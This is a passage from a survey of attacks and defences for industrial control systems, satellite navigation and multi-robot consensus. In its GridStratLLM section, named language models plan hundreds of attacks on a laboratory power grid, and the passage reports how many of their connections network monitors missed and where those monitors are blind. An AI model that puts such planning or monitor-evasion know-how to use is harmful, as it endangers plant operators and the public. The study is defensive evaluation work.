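Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. One, PA%K, credits a whole attack only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacements with random detectors on datasets other than SWaT. None was easy to fool with a single random run, but a researcher can still get impressive scores on some of them by making many runs and publishing only the best. Under affiliation F1, the best of 41 random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of the data series. Under PA%K and most measures based on precision and recall, it did so on at most 14%.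 Lyu recommends those measures and asks researchers to report a single run or disclose how many they made.

The SWaT dataset has problems that better scoring doesn't fix. Sarfraz and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. Attacks also make up a far larger share of the data than you would expect in a working plant, which makes detectors' precision look better than it would be there.

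### Attackers who know about the detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) uses data from water-distribution systems to study attackers who try to fool a learned detector, which the SWaT attackers did not try to do. On WADI, a sister testbed to SWaT, falsifying the readings of 4 of 82 sensors reduced a detector's recall from 68% to 12%.

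These attackers could learn from recorded data what normal readings look like, so they didn't need the exact physical equations that a perfectly hidden attack requires. Some also didn't know the detector's design, yet their falsified readings still worked against three types of neural network. Erba and colleagues also carried out the attacks in real time on a physical testbed.

Replaying old readings, the method Stuxnet used, did much worse. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, replay caused more alarms, because the old readings no longer matched the genuine ones from the rest of the plant. A learned detector therefore gives some protection against an intruder who replays only part of the data. Authenticating every sensor's signal would be a stronger defence, but it would be costly and wouldn't help if the attacker broke into the computer that runs the detector.

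### When normal operation changes

A detector also loses accuracy if the plant's normal behaviour drifts from the data the detector was trained on. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five detectors on SWaT without point adjustment. They scored each detector's prediction errors and set a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. In the later recording, four of the five flagged about 80% of normal moments. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. The study didn't identify the physical cause of the drift.

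Some test designs would partly hide such a problem. For one of its detectors, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) takes the normal test data from the end of the same seven-day recording that supplied the training data, so it never tests the detector on normal operation during the following four days.

One remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal behavior from recent data, but if an attack lasts long enough, the detector will start to treat it as normal. Shi and colleagues updated from the previous 12 hours of data, and SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours, enough to fill most of that window. They tried pausing the updates whenever alarms were frequent, with mixed results. Their measure was the chance that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random moment during an attack than to a random normal moment, which would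 be 0.5 for guessing. One detector improved from 0.848 to 0.920, but GeCo, which had not needed an update, fell from 0.887 to 0.518.

For a detector called NSIBF, updating only the alarm threshold was enough to reduce the false-alarm rate from about 80% to 3.3%, with a detection rate of 71%. Even at that rate, if an attacker were active in only 1 moment in 1,000, about 98% of the flagged moments would be false alarms. Across three testbeds, Shi and colleagues got the best average result by updating only the detectors whose errors had stayed high for most of the recording. They chose these detectors after the recording was complete, so an operator would need a version that works on live data.

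### Finding the device that caused the alarm

After an alarm, operators need to know which device to isolate. The device whose readings differ most from the expected values may only be showing the effects of an attack on another device. For instance, if an intruder opens a valve, the tank-level gauge may correctly report an unexpected level.

*ShaTS* (2025) calculates how much each device contributed to an alarm. In one SWaT attack on a valve in the first stage, it attributed the alarm mostly to that stage's level gauge. In an attack on a pump, it attributed 82% of the alarm to the pump. In an attack on a valve in the fifth stage, it attributed the alarm to a pressure sensor in the same stage. It identified the right stage all three times but the right device only once. An operator could use such a result to decide where to send an engineer, but it would be a poor basis for automatically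 disconnecting a device.

Other researchers report better results. The developers of the 2018 neural network reported 95% accuracy in identifying the most suspicious sensors. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) reports that its network almost always identified the attacked device in the plant's first stage, along with other devices the attack affected. But the paper argues that records taken once a second generally can't reveal the root cause, because an attack and its consequences can appear in the same record. Faster logging at the controllers would preserve more of the order of events.

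### GridStratLLM: attacks planned by language models

People designed SWaT's 36 attacks, while *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) used language models to plan 436 attacks on a laboratory grid at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The grid combines real industrial controllers with simulated solar, wind and battery plants, which report to a commercial SCADA system. The recordings last about 24 hours, including almost two hours of normal operation.

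The experiment assumed an intruder with access to the network, so the models didn't have to break in. The researchers also told the models which devices communicated and what signals they exchanged. For each attack, the software randomly chose one of five unsafe states, such as manipulated control commands. The model could look up recent readings and its own earlier plans before deciding which values to change, by how much and when. Attack programs intercepted the traffic between two devices and altered the values in transit. In 212 attacks the model coordinated more than one of these programs, almost always two.

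Two network monitors watched the traffic: Zeek, which is open source, and a commercial product.

| Model | Attacks (coordinated) | Attacker connections | Caught by commercial monitor | Caught by Zeek | Attacks judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 149 (26) | 15 | 40.0% | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 118 (88) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first run | 69 (62) | 23 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 77.9% |
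| Claude Sonnet 4.6, second run | 46 (23) | 23 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 (13) | 17 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 25.9% |

The commercial monitor caught an average of 33.1% of the attacker's connections. The paper gives the same average for Zeek, but the figures for Zeek's individual runs average 30.4%. These are percentages of distinct connections, not attacks, so they don't show how many of the 436 attacks would have gone unnoticed. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer don't give a false-alarm rate.

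Both monitors look for new connections, ports and protocols, but neither checks whether the values in a message make sense. They would therefore miss an attacker who changes a battery's reported charge inside an otherwise ordinary message. The commercial monitor also has a maintenance mode, in which it raises no alarms and learns to treat every connection as normal. An intruder who connects during maintenance can therefore remain undetected afterwards, much as a detector that keeps updating can learn to treat a long attack as normal.

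After the start-up period, an unusual number of broken-off connections in one industrial protocol also strongly indicated an attack. Operators could add an alarm for that pattern, although a more careful attacker might avoid causing it.

The success rates in the table come from another language model, which compared readings taken during each attack with those from just before and after. It counted an attack as successful if at least one signal showed signs of modification, which doesn't prove that the plant reached an unsafe state. The judgments suggest that many changes were visible in the readings, which the kind of detector tested on SWaT would monitor. The judging model had an advantage over such a detector because it had the timing of the attack and the size of the change. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer have published the plant readings and network traffic, so other researchers can test how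 well a detector does without that information.

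## Ships and drones given false satellite positions

A detector at a water plant can compare dozens of sensors with one another, but a small drone, or a ship far from land, may have only one precise source of position, a receiver for GPS, Galileo or another satellite navigation system. An attacker who spoofs that receiver can therefore steer the vehicle without touching its software.

### How a receiver finds its position

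Each satellite broadcasts a timed code and a navigation message, which gives the satellite's orbit and the error of its clock. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, write the result as

*ρ* = *r* + *b* − *c*·*dt* + *I* + *T* + *ε*

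Here *ρ* is the measured distance, *r* is the true distance, *b* is the receiver's clock error expressed in metres, *c* is the speed of light and *dt* is the satellite's clock error. *I* and *T* are delays in two layers of the atmosphere, and *ε* is noise. The navigation message and standard atmospheric models supply *dt*, *I* and *T*. The receiver still has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

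A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, so an attacker who controls those times can control the calculated position. Shifting a signal's arrival by one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 m. Military GPS codes are designed to be unpredictable, but Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil codes have no encryption or authentication, their specifications are public, and most of the navigation message is easy to predict. The genuine signals are also very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out.

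### The Texas trials

In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested a spoofing device on a drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone, an unmodified Hornet Mini weighing about 10 pounds, hovered some 60 feet above the ground. From a hilltop 620 m away, the device received the real satellite signals and transmitted matching ones, aligned to within a few metres of the genuine signals at the drone's antenna. The false signals were slightly stronger, so the drone's receiver began to follow them (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*).

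The operator then made the receiver report a movement that wasn't happening, and the flight controller moved the drone the opposite way to compensate. When the receiver reported a climb, the drone descended. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control. The drone had an altimeter, and its software ignored the satellite altitude but still used the satellite vertical speed to predict height, so a false vertical speed was enough to force the drone down. Precise steering was much harder, because the operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment.

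A year later the team took the device aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They made the yacht's reported position drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, as if an ocean current were pushing it. The captain steered to keep the reported position within 200 m of the planned line, which took the yacht itself off the line. Once the yacht was 200 m off, the team raised the drift to 2 m/s. They stopped the drift at about 700 m, leaving the yacht on a track parallel to the planned line.

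The bridge display showed the ship on course throughout. According to Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops*, no alarm went off, and the captain said afterwards that the bridge was "absolutely unaware of any difference".

### Signal strength and direction

Many attacks are cruder than these. Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, describes the usual pattern in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026). Strong jamming first makes receivers lose the true satellites. They then search for anything that resembles a satellite signal and lock on to a false one that is even stronger than the jamming. A meter that measures total radio power would detect the increase immediately.

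The same meter would probably have missed the attack on the drone, because the false signals were only slightly stronger than the real ones. But the real signals are still present in such an attack and distort the signal's shape inside the receiver, so the receiver can look for that distortion. Shepard and colleagues caution that signals reflected from buildings or water cause similar distortions, particularly when the receiver is moving.

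The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect this difference, and should in principle have exposed both Texas attacks. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could imitate some of the spread. The extra antennas also add cost and bulk, which matter less on a ship than on a small drone.

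### Agreement among satellites

A receiver can usually pick up more than four satellites, so it can check the extra measurements against the rest, much as the residual test checks extra meters on a grid. This exposes a faulty satellite, or a spoofer who replaces only some of the signals.

It fails against a spoofer who replaces every signal, for the same reason that the residual test fails against coordinated false readings. The Texas device calculated up to 14 signals to match a single false position, so they agreed with one another. A spare receiver doesn't help, because it picks up the same false signals.

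An attacker must counterfeit more signals to fool a receiver that uses several satellite systems. Aircraft don't yet have this protection. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas trials, says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* that the GPS receivers built into aircraft can all use only the oldest civil GPS signal.

### Inertial sensors

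An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and software adds up these measurements to track movement from a known starting point. The unit uses no radio signals, so when someone spoofs the satellite receiver, the inertial and satellite positions begin to disagree. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes detectors that look for this disagreement.

The weakness of the method is that small errors accumulate. If the unit has a constant, uncorrected acceleration error *a*, its position error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². Take an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity:

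after one minute, ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m

after ten minutes, ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 m

The detector has to tolerate at least this much disagreement, or it will raise false alarms. It will catch a sudden 500 m jump in position, but not a slow enough drift. In the yacht trial, the false drift could reach its full speed of 0.5 m/s in about 17 seconds. After a minute, the false position would have been about 26 m out, more than the 18 m allowance. If the team had taken 50 seconds to build up the same speed, the false position would never have exceeded the allowance, and the yacht would still have been 200 m off course in about seven minutes.

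Resetting the inertial position from the satellite receiver every minute doesn't solve the problem, because each reset also adopts the false position and speed. Sensors with a tenth of the error do help, cutting the allowance to 180 m after ten minutes. Smartphones have poor inertial sensors and airliners have high-quality ones, but Shaw (2025) points out in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* that ships have few such backups.

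The same growth in error limits how long a vehicle can navigate by inertial sensors alone. An error of 1,800 m may be harmless in mid-ocean, but it would put a ship aground in a harbour channel. Outages can last much longer than ten minutes. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports that aircraft receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. After 30 minutes, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would put the inertial position more than 10 km out.

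### Compass, radar and charts

A ship's crew or chart software can also work out the ship's position from its compass heading and speed through the water, an older method called dead reckoning. The main source of error is the current, which neither instrument measures. Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector that compares the dead-reckoning position with the satellite position, and chose the interval between comparisons that works best against the most damaging attack. They allowed one false alarm a month.

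If the ship can safely stray 3 km, the best interval between comparisons is about 100 minutes, and the worst attack still has a 67% chance of taking the ship past that limit before an alarm. That chance is close to zero with a 7 km limit and was about 90% for the yacht's 200 m corridor. When the researchers ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data, it missed the slow drift. It caught the faster one before the yacht was 700 m off in four of five runs, which differed only in when the comparisons began. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the detector had to assume a constant 15 knots.

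Near land, radar can provide a better check on the ship's position. If the officer overlays the radar image on the electronic chart and the position is false, the two coastlines won't line up. But tides, coarse charts and radar errors often cause a mismatch too, so many crews don't trust the comparison. It also doesn't work beyond about 20 km from shore, where the coastline doesn't appear on radar.

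Crews can also explain away good evidence that their position is wrong. In 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* lost its GPS signal when an antenna cable came loose, and its navigation unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 km off course. The crew misidentified one buoy, disregarded the absence of another and ran aground near Nantucket. This was an accident, and the crew would have had even less warning if the receiver had been spoofed.

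### Signed navigation messages

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. This free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry an OSNMA-capable tachograph, which records driving times.

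A Galileo satellite adds a short tag to its messages, computed with a secret key, and broadcasts the key later. The receiver stores the message and tag until the key arrives, then uses the key to check that they match. An attacker can't use the released key to forge messages, because the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the key's release. To confirm that the key itself came from Galileo, the receiver traces it back through a chain of one-way calculations to a root key, which it verifies with Galileo's public key.

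OSNMA therefore catches a spoofer who invents or alters navigation messages, but it doesn't protect the arrival times from which the receiver calculates distance. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes an attack in which the spoofer retransmits the genuine message, including its tags, with false timing. The message passes the check, but the receiver calculates the wrong position. The receiver's clock limits how old a replayed message can be, but *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports a successful attack on a receiver with OSNMA in which the delay was kept under 30 seconds.

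Galileo plans to address this with its Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts the ranging code itself on one frequency. The receiver records a few hundredths of a second of raw signal, waits for the key and then looks for the encrypted sequence in the recording. Its position there gives an authenticated arrival time, but the receiver gets this result at least 10 seconds after the signal arrives. An attacker can't generate the sequence in advance but could still record and rebroadcast the whole signal, so the receiver would also need to check the signal's power and look for traces of the original signals.

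The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the service's signal on nearly all Galileo satellites. In September 2026, Galan-Figueras and colleagues reported that only two satellites were transmitting the encrypted signal and that the two were never in view at the same time. Using one satellite and an antenna at a known position, the researchers obtained an authenticated time but not an authenticated position.

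### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices at once. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps working but gives a false position. Many published counts of interference don't separate the two, and *SIB 2022-02R4*, a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that no cockpit alert shows the crew which one they are experiencing.

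IATA recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. These figures come from aircraft recorders and can miss spoofing that leaves a receiver with a signal. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) reports that at sea, the maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, affecting 124,235 vessels over the quarter.

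The war in Iran caused both jamming and spoofing. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2026 more than 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf had disrupted navigation. Some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant, a sign of spoofing. Another company, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 affected vessels by 3 March, so the two firms probably define interference differently.

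The best-known suspected victim of spoofing is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Several analysts blamed spoofing, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed it. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case by showing that in January 2025 other ships in the area had reported false straight tracks along the same latitude as the *Antonia*'s, to the fifth decimal place.

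What looks like spoofing can have another cause. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages, and ship-tracking data showed jumps that looked like spoofing. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes minutes of the local harbour safety committee that list a GPS test as the likely cause.

On 9 November 2026, a 20-minute burst of GPS interference over the North Sea affected about 140 aircraft. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), which gives an earlier, lower count, reports that Dutch air traffic control considered deliberate jamming the likely cause. Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam had trouble with satellite navigation, and all landed safely. A Russian warship was escorting three cargo ships through the area, and a former naval intelligence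 officer said the warship was almost certainly the source. Hexbird, the firm that analysed the flight data, neither identified the convoy as the source nor ruled it out, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘First Time This Far West’* (2026).

Governments have been firmer about who is responsible for the interference in the Baltic. In *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026), fourteen European states attribute it to Russia. Russia has denied such accusations.

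### After the alarm

IATA advises pilots to check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial systems and what they can see, and to confirm it with air traffic control before troubleshooting. They should then navigate by those other means and make a conventional approach. Controllers can guide an aircraft by radar, as they did at Amsterdam.

A ship's crew has to do more of this itself. *GNSS disruption at sea*, from the marine insurer UK P&I Club, recommends radar ranges and bearings, visual fixes, depth soundings and dead reckoning, and tells officers to call the master early. UKMTO (2025), the British naval office that advises merchant ships, told vessels in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz not to rely solely on electronic navigation or autopilots. Britain also plans to have a network of ground transmitters called eLoran fully working by 2030, which will give ships with suitable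 receivers a position that doesn't depend on satellites.

A drone without a pilot needs these steps in its software. Shepard and colleagues recommended that civil drones above 18 pounds be able to resist or detect a set of standard spoofing attacks, and that they switch to a mode that works without GPS when they detect one. With inertial sensors like those in the example, the drone might then have a minute or two to land or hand control to a remote pilot. If the spoofing began before the alarm, the software should start from the last position that there is good reason to trust, rather than the latest one.

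An attacker may try to force a system onto its fallback. Iran captured a CIA drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer said that his country had jammed the drone's communications and then spoofed its GPS. Shepard and colleagues found the claims highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested that the spoofing could have worked if Iran had jammed those signals and the drone was programmed to switch to civil GPS, which is much easier to counterfeit. A backup controller that takes over automatically creates the same risk if it is easier to deceive than the main system.

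### When another ship's position is false

Ships also rely on positions that other ships send them. Passenger ships and vessels above 300 gross tons must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed, partly to prevent collisions. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver. A false position can therefore mean that someone has sent the receiver false signals or that the crew is deliberately misleading others.

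Raymaker and colleagues compared many ships at once to tell whether false positions came from an outside transmitter or from the ship itself. Their software treats a report as implausible if it puts the ship on land, gives a speed above 60 knots, or is more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier movement would have put it. The software records an anomaly when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour are implausible. Anomalies on many unrelated ships in the same place at the same time probably come from an outside transmitter, while an anomaly on only one ship may come from faulty equipment or a crew falsifying the data.

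In data from November 2024 to February 2025, they found 31 persistent trouble spots, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software flagged at most 1% of vessels. It would have missed the Texas yacht, which was only 700 m off course. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a similar tool, also flagged events near Amsterdam and Stockholm that may have been data errors. Its developers warn that AIS alone can't establish who is responsible.

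The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, is a likely case of deliberate falsification. It reported positions inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably also falsified their positions, depending on how strict the test was. A ship that switches AIS off attracts the attention of insurers and ports, so sending a false track is often safer than sending none. The false track is meant for distant observers, since anyone nearby can see the ship.

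Nearby ships can also use radar, which measures another vessel's distance and bearing without relying on its broadcasts. If a single vessel's AIS position differs from its radar position, that vessel's data is probably false. If every vessel's AIS position is off by the same distance in the same direction, the officer should suspect the receiver on their own ship.

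## Robots and grid controllers that must agree when some of them lie

Robots in a fleet and controllers on a grid have to agree on one value or command before they act, but they often can't check one another's reports the way a ship's officer can check another vessel's reported position by radar. If two controllers disagree about whether a line is out of service, one of them may restore power while a crew is working on it. The hardest case is a Byzantine member, which may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different members.

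### Why three members are not enough

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that members of a group exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement even if *f* of them lie only if the group has at least 3*f* + 1 members in all. They wrote about generals besieging a city, but the argument applies equally to controllers.

Suppose controller A sends a command, "open" or "close", to controllers B and C, which each operate a breaker. Honest receivers must carry out the same command, and if A is honest, that must be the command A sent. Because A may have sent different commands to B and C, they send each other the commands they received.

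Controller B receives "open" from A, while C reports having received "close". Either C is lying or A sent two different commands, and B can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, A is honest and B must open its breaker, so B must open in both cases. If A is the liar, C has received "close" from A and a report of "open" from B. By the same reasoning C must close its breaker, so the two honest controllers do opposite things.

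A fourth controller, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A sent them, and each takes the majority of the three values. If D lies, B and C each still have two true copies. If A lies, the other three are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same decision, using an agreed default if there is no majority.

Three computers can't withstand one of them being compromised, so six members can't withstand two liars. If they could, three computers could each run two of the six members and withstand one compromised computer, which would count as two liars. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of members needed. The original method needs 9 messages for one command among four members with one possible liar, and 3,609 among ten members with three.

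Signatures remove the need for a fourth member. If A signs its commands, C can't forge one. When B and C exchange what they received and find A's signature on both "open" and "close", they know A is compromised, and both follow the default. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures, a group can withstand any number of liars, as long as the honest members can reach one another without going through a liar. The proof assumes that messages between honest members always arrive and that a receiver can tell when one is missing.

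Signatures let honest members detect a member that sends conflicting values, but not one that sends everyone the same false reading. Agreement guarantees only that honest members use the same value, which may come from a broken or falsified sensor. Lamport and colleagues therefore also recommended using several separate sensors for important inputs.

### Discarding extreme values

Controllers that track a changing quantity need a faster method that they can repeat every few seconds. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a filtering rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The operator first chooses *F*, the number of lying neighbours each member should be able to withstand. In each round, a member collects its neighbours' values and discards the *F* highest of those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer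 than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a controller's estimate of the grid frequency is 50.0 hertz, and its neighbours report 49.9, 50.1, 50.2 and 60. The plain average of the five values is 52.04. With *F* = 1, the controller discards 60 and 49.9 and averages 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2, which gives 50.1. It discards the honest 49.9 along with the false 60 because it can't identify which neighbour is lying.

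The liar still has a little influence. If it reports 40 instead of 60, the controller discards 40 and 50.2, and the result is 50.0. No false report can move the result outside the range from 50.0 to 50.1. Over many rounds, though, a liar that keeps repeating one value may be able to pull the group to any point within the range of the honest members' starting values. That hardly matters if the honest values differ by a tenth of a hertz, but it matters more if they are estimates of a ship's position spread over a kilometre.

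With plain averaging, a single member that ignores the others can pull the group to any value. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members and had the best-connected one lie. It drove the others outside their starting range under plain averaging, but under W-MSR they agreed on a value within that range. With W-MSR they still agreed, though more slowly, when about half the links failed in nine of every ten rounds.

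### Networks that deadlock

W-MSR can fail to reach agreement even when nobody is lying. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four, where each member has links to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. If one group starts at 49.9 and the other at 50.1, then with *F* = 2 every member discards both values from the other group as extremes, and neither group's value ever changes.

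An attacker would have to remove five members to split this network, so it is well connected by the usual measure. That would be enough for methods in which members know the layout of the whole network. Members using W-MSR know only their own neighbours, so their network needs a property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group.

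If each honest member has at most *F* Byzantine neighbours, W-MSR succeeds exactly when the network formed by the honest members alone is (*F* + 1)-robust. For any two non-overlapping groups of honest members, some member of one group then has at least *F* + 1 honest neighbours outside its own group. It can discard at most *F* of those neighbours' values, so it always keeps at least one, and the two groups can't settle on different values. Operators don't know in advance which members will be honest, but they can guarantee this condition by making the whole network (2*F* + 1)-robust.

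A network of *h* members is most robust when every member is linked to every other, which gives it a robustness of *h*/2, rounded up. If *F* of *n* members are dishonest, the network of *n* − *F* honest members can reach the required robustness of *F* + 1 only if *n* is at least 3*F* + 1, which is the 1982 bound.

Lying members are easier to withstand if they can only broadcast, so that all their neighbours receive the same value. For up to *F* such liars in the whole network, the exact condition again applies to every pair of non-overlapping groups. In each pair, either every member of one group must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least *F* + 1 members of the two groups combined must have that many neighbours outside their own group.

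Checking these conditions is difficult on a large network. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) proved that testing for *r*-robustness is coNP-complete for any *r* of 2 or more, so nobody knows an efficient method that works on every network. Building a robust network is easier. An engineer can start with a small, fully connected group and link each new member to enough existing ones. With three links per newcomer, the network can withstand one broadcasting liar.

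Mobile robots can't rely on a fixed layout. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that a robot may have so few neighbours that it discards every value it receives. The fleet then fails to agree even if no robot is lying.

### Robots that pay to report

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested another defence on real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. They had 24 small wheeled robots estimate the share of white tiles on a floor. The true share was 25%, and up to nine of the robots always reported 0%.

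The robots maintained a blockchain, a shared ledger that each robot kept a copy of. A program on the ledger charged 40 tokens for each report, discarded reports too far from the group's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose reports it accepted got their tokens back, plus an equal share of what the others had forfeited. If it rejected 3 of 16 reports, the other 13 robots gained about 9 tokens each. All the robots received free tokens at longer and longer intervals, but those that kept sending bad reports soon had too few to take part.

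With nine liars, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would have been about 9 points too low. Nine out of 24 is more than a third, but these robots lied only about the tiles and sent everyone the same reports. The ledger becomes untrustworthy if an attacker controls more than half the robots. The system also penalised some honest robots. In one long run, two that sent poor estimates early on, when they had sampled few tiles, earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots.

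In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated a subtler lie than reporting 0%. The filter had a published margin of 10 percentage points, so the liars always reported 9 points below the current estimate. The filter accepted these reports, and the estimate drifted towards zero as more liars joined. If honest robots all report 25% and a third of the swarm lies this way, the estimate settles 4.5 points too low and the liars never lose a token. Once liars outnumber honest robots by more than 10 to 9, the estimate falls more than 10 points below the truth, and the filter starts rejecting the honest reports.

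*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) reports a similar gap for robots that jointly train a machine-learning model. The swarm always rejected models from faulty robots but accepted most of those from malicious ones.

### Coordinated attacks on twelve real robots

In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues tested a stricter protocol against robots that attacked together. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a marked landmark. Each robot staked reputation tokens on its vote, and the group decided by majority once the stakes on a proposal exceeded two thirds of the maximum possible.

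If the requirement were higher than two-thirds, compromised robots with just under a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent, and if it were lower, they could supply more than half the stakes on a proposal and decide it themselves. Signed messages don't remove the one-third limit here, because the group can't wait for everyone and can't tell a silent attacker from a robot stuck behind an obstacle.

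The researchers ran 200 trials on the physical robots, with up to four attackers. Depending on the trial, the attackers voted for false landmarks, abstained, did both, or got in the way of the other robots, sometimes by forming a wall in front of the landmark. The group rejected every proposal based on the attackers' false observations. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four increased it much more.

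Pacheco and colleagues also ran 400 longer simulations, each with four attackers. The attackers took over in five runs, which the published curves leave out. They started every run with exactly a third of the tokens, so a single mistake by an honest robot could be enough to let them take over. In the other runs, the attackers lost tokens with each correct agreement, and the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements.

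### Voting agents on an industrial network

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT*, Singh, Roy and Agrawal (2026) had agents vote on whether to cut off a suspicious device. They installed 25 agents on gateways, the computers that connect local equipment to the wider network, and each agent watched about 80 emulated devices. When an agent noticed unusual traffic, it asked the others for a threat score between 0 and 1 and averaged the replies, giving more weight to nearby agents and to those with a good voting record. If the average exceeded 0.75 and enough agents had replied, the agents quarantined the device.

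| Compromised agents | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 9.5% |

Agents that decided alone were 88.7% accurate, so voting offered little benefit when 40% of agents were compromised. The tests combined real normal traffic with synthetic attacks, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

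The compromised agents in these tests voted at random, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could do more damage. Suppose honest agents give a genuine attack a score of 0.9 and all votes carry equal weight. Random scores average 0.5, so if 30% of agents vote at random, the group's average is about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and it still quarantines the device. But if compromised agents all vote 0, five of the 25 agents are enough to prevent the quarantine, because the average falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The system should withstand eight compromised agents, but the paper's argument for that limit covers only liars who vote as high as possible, which would cause a false quarantine.

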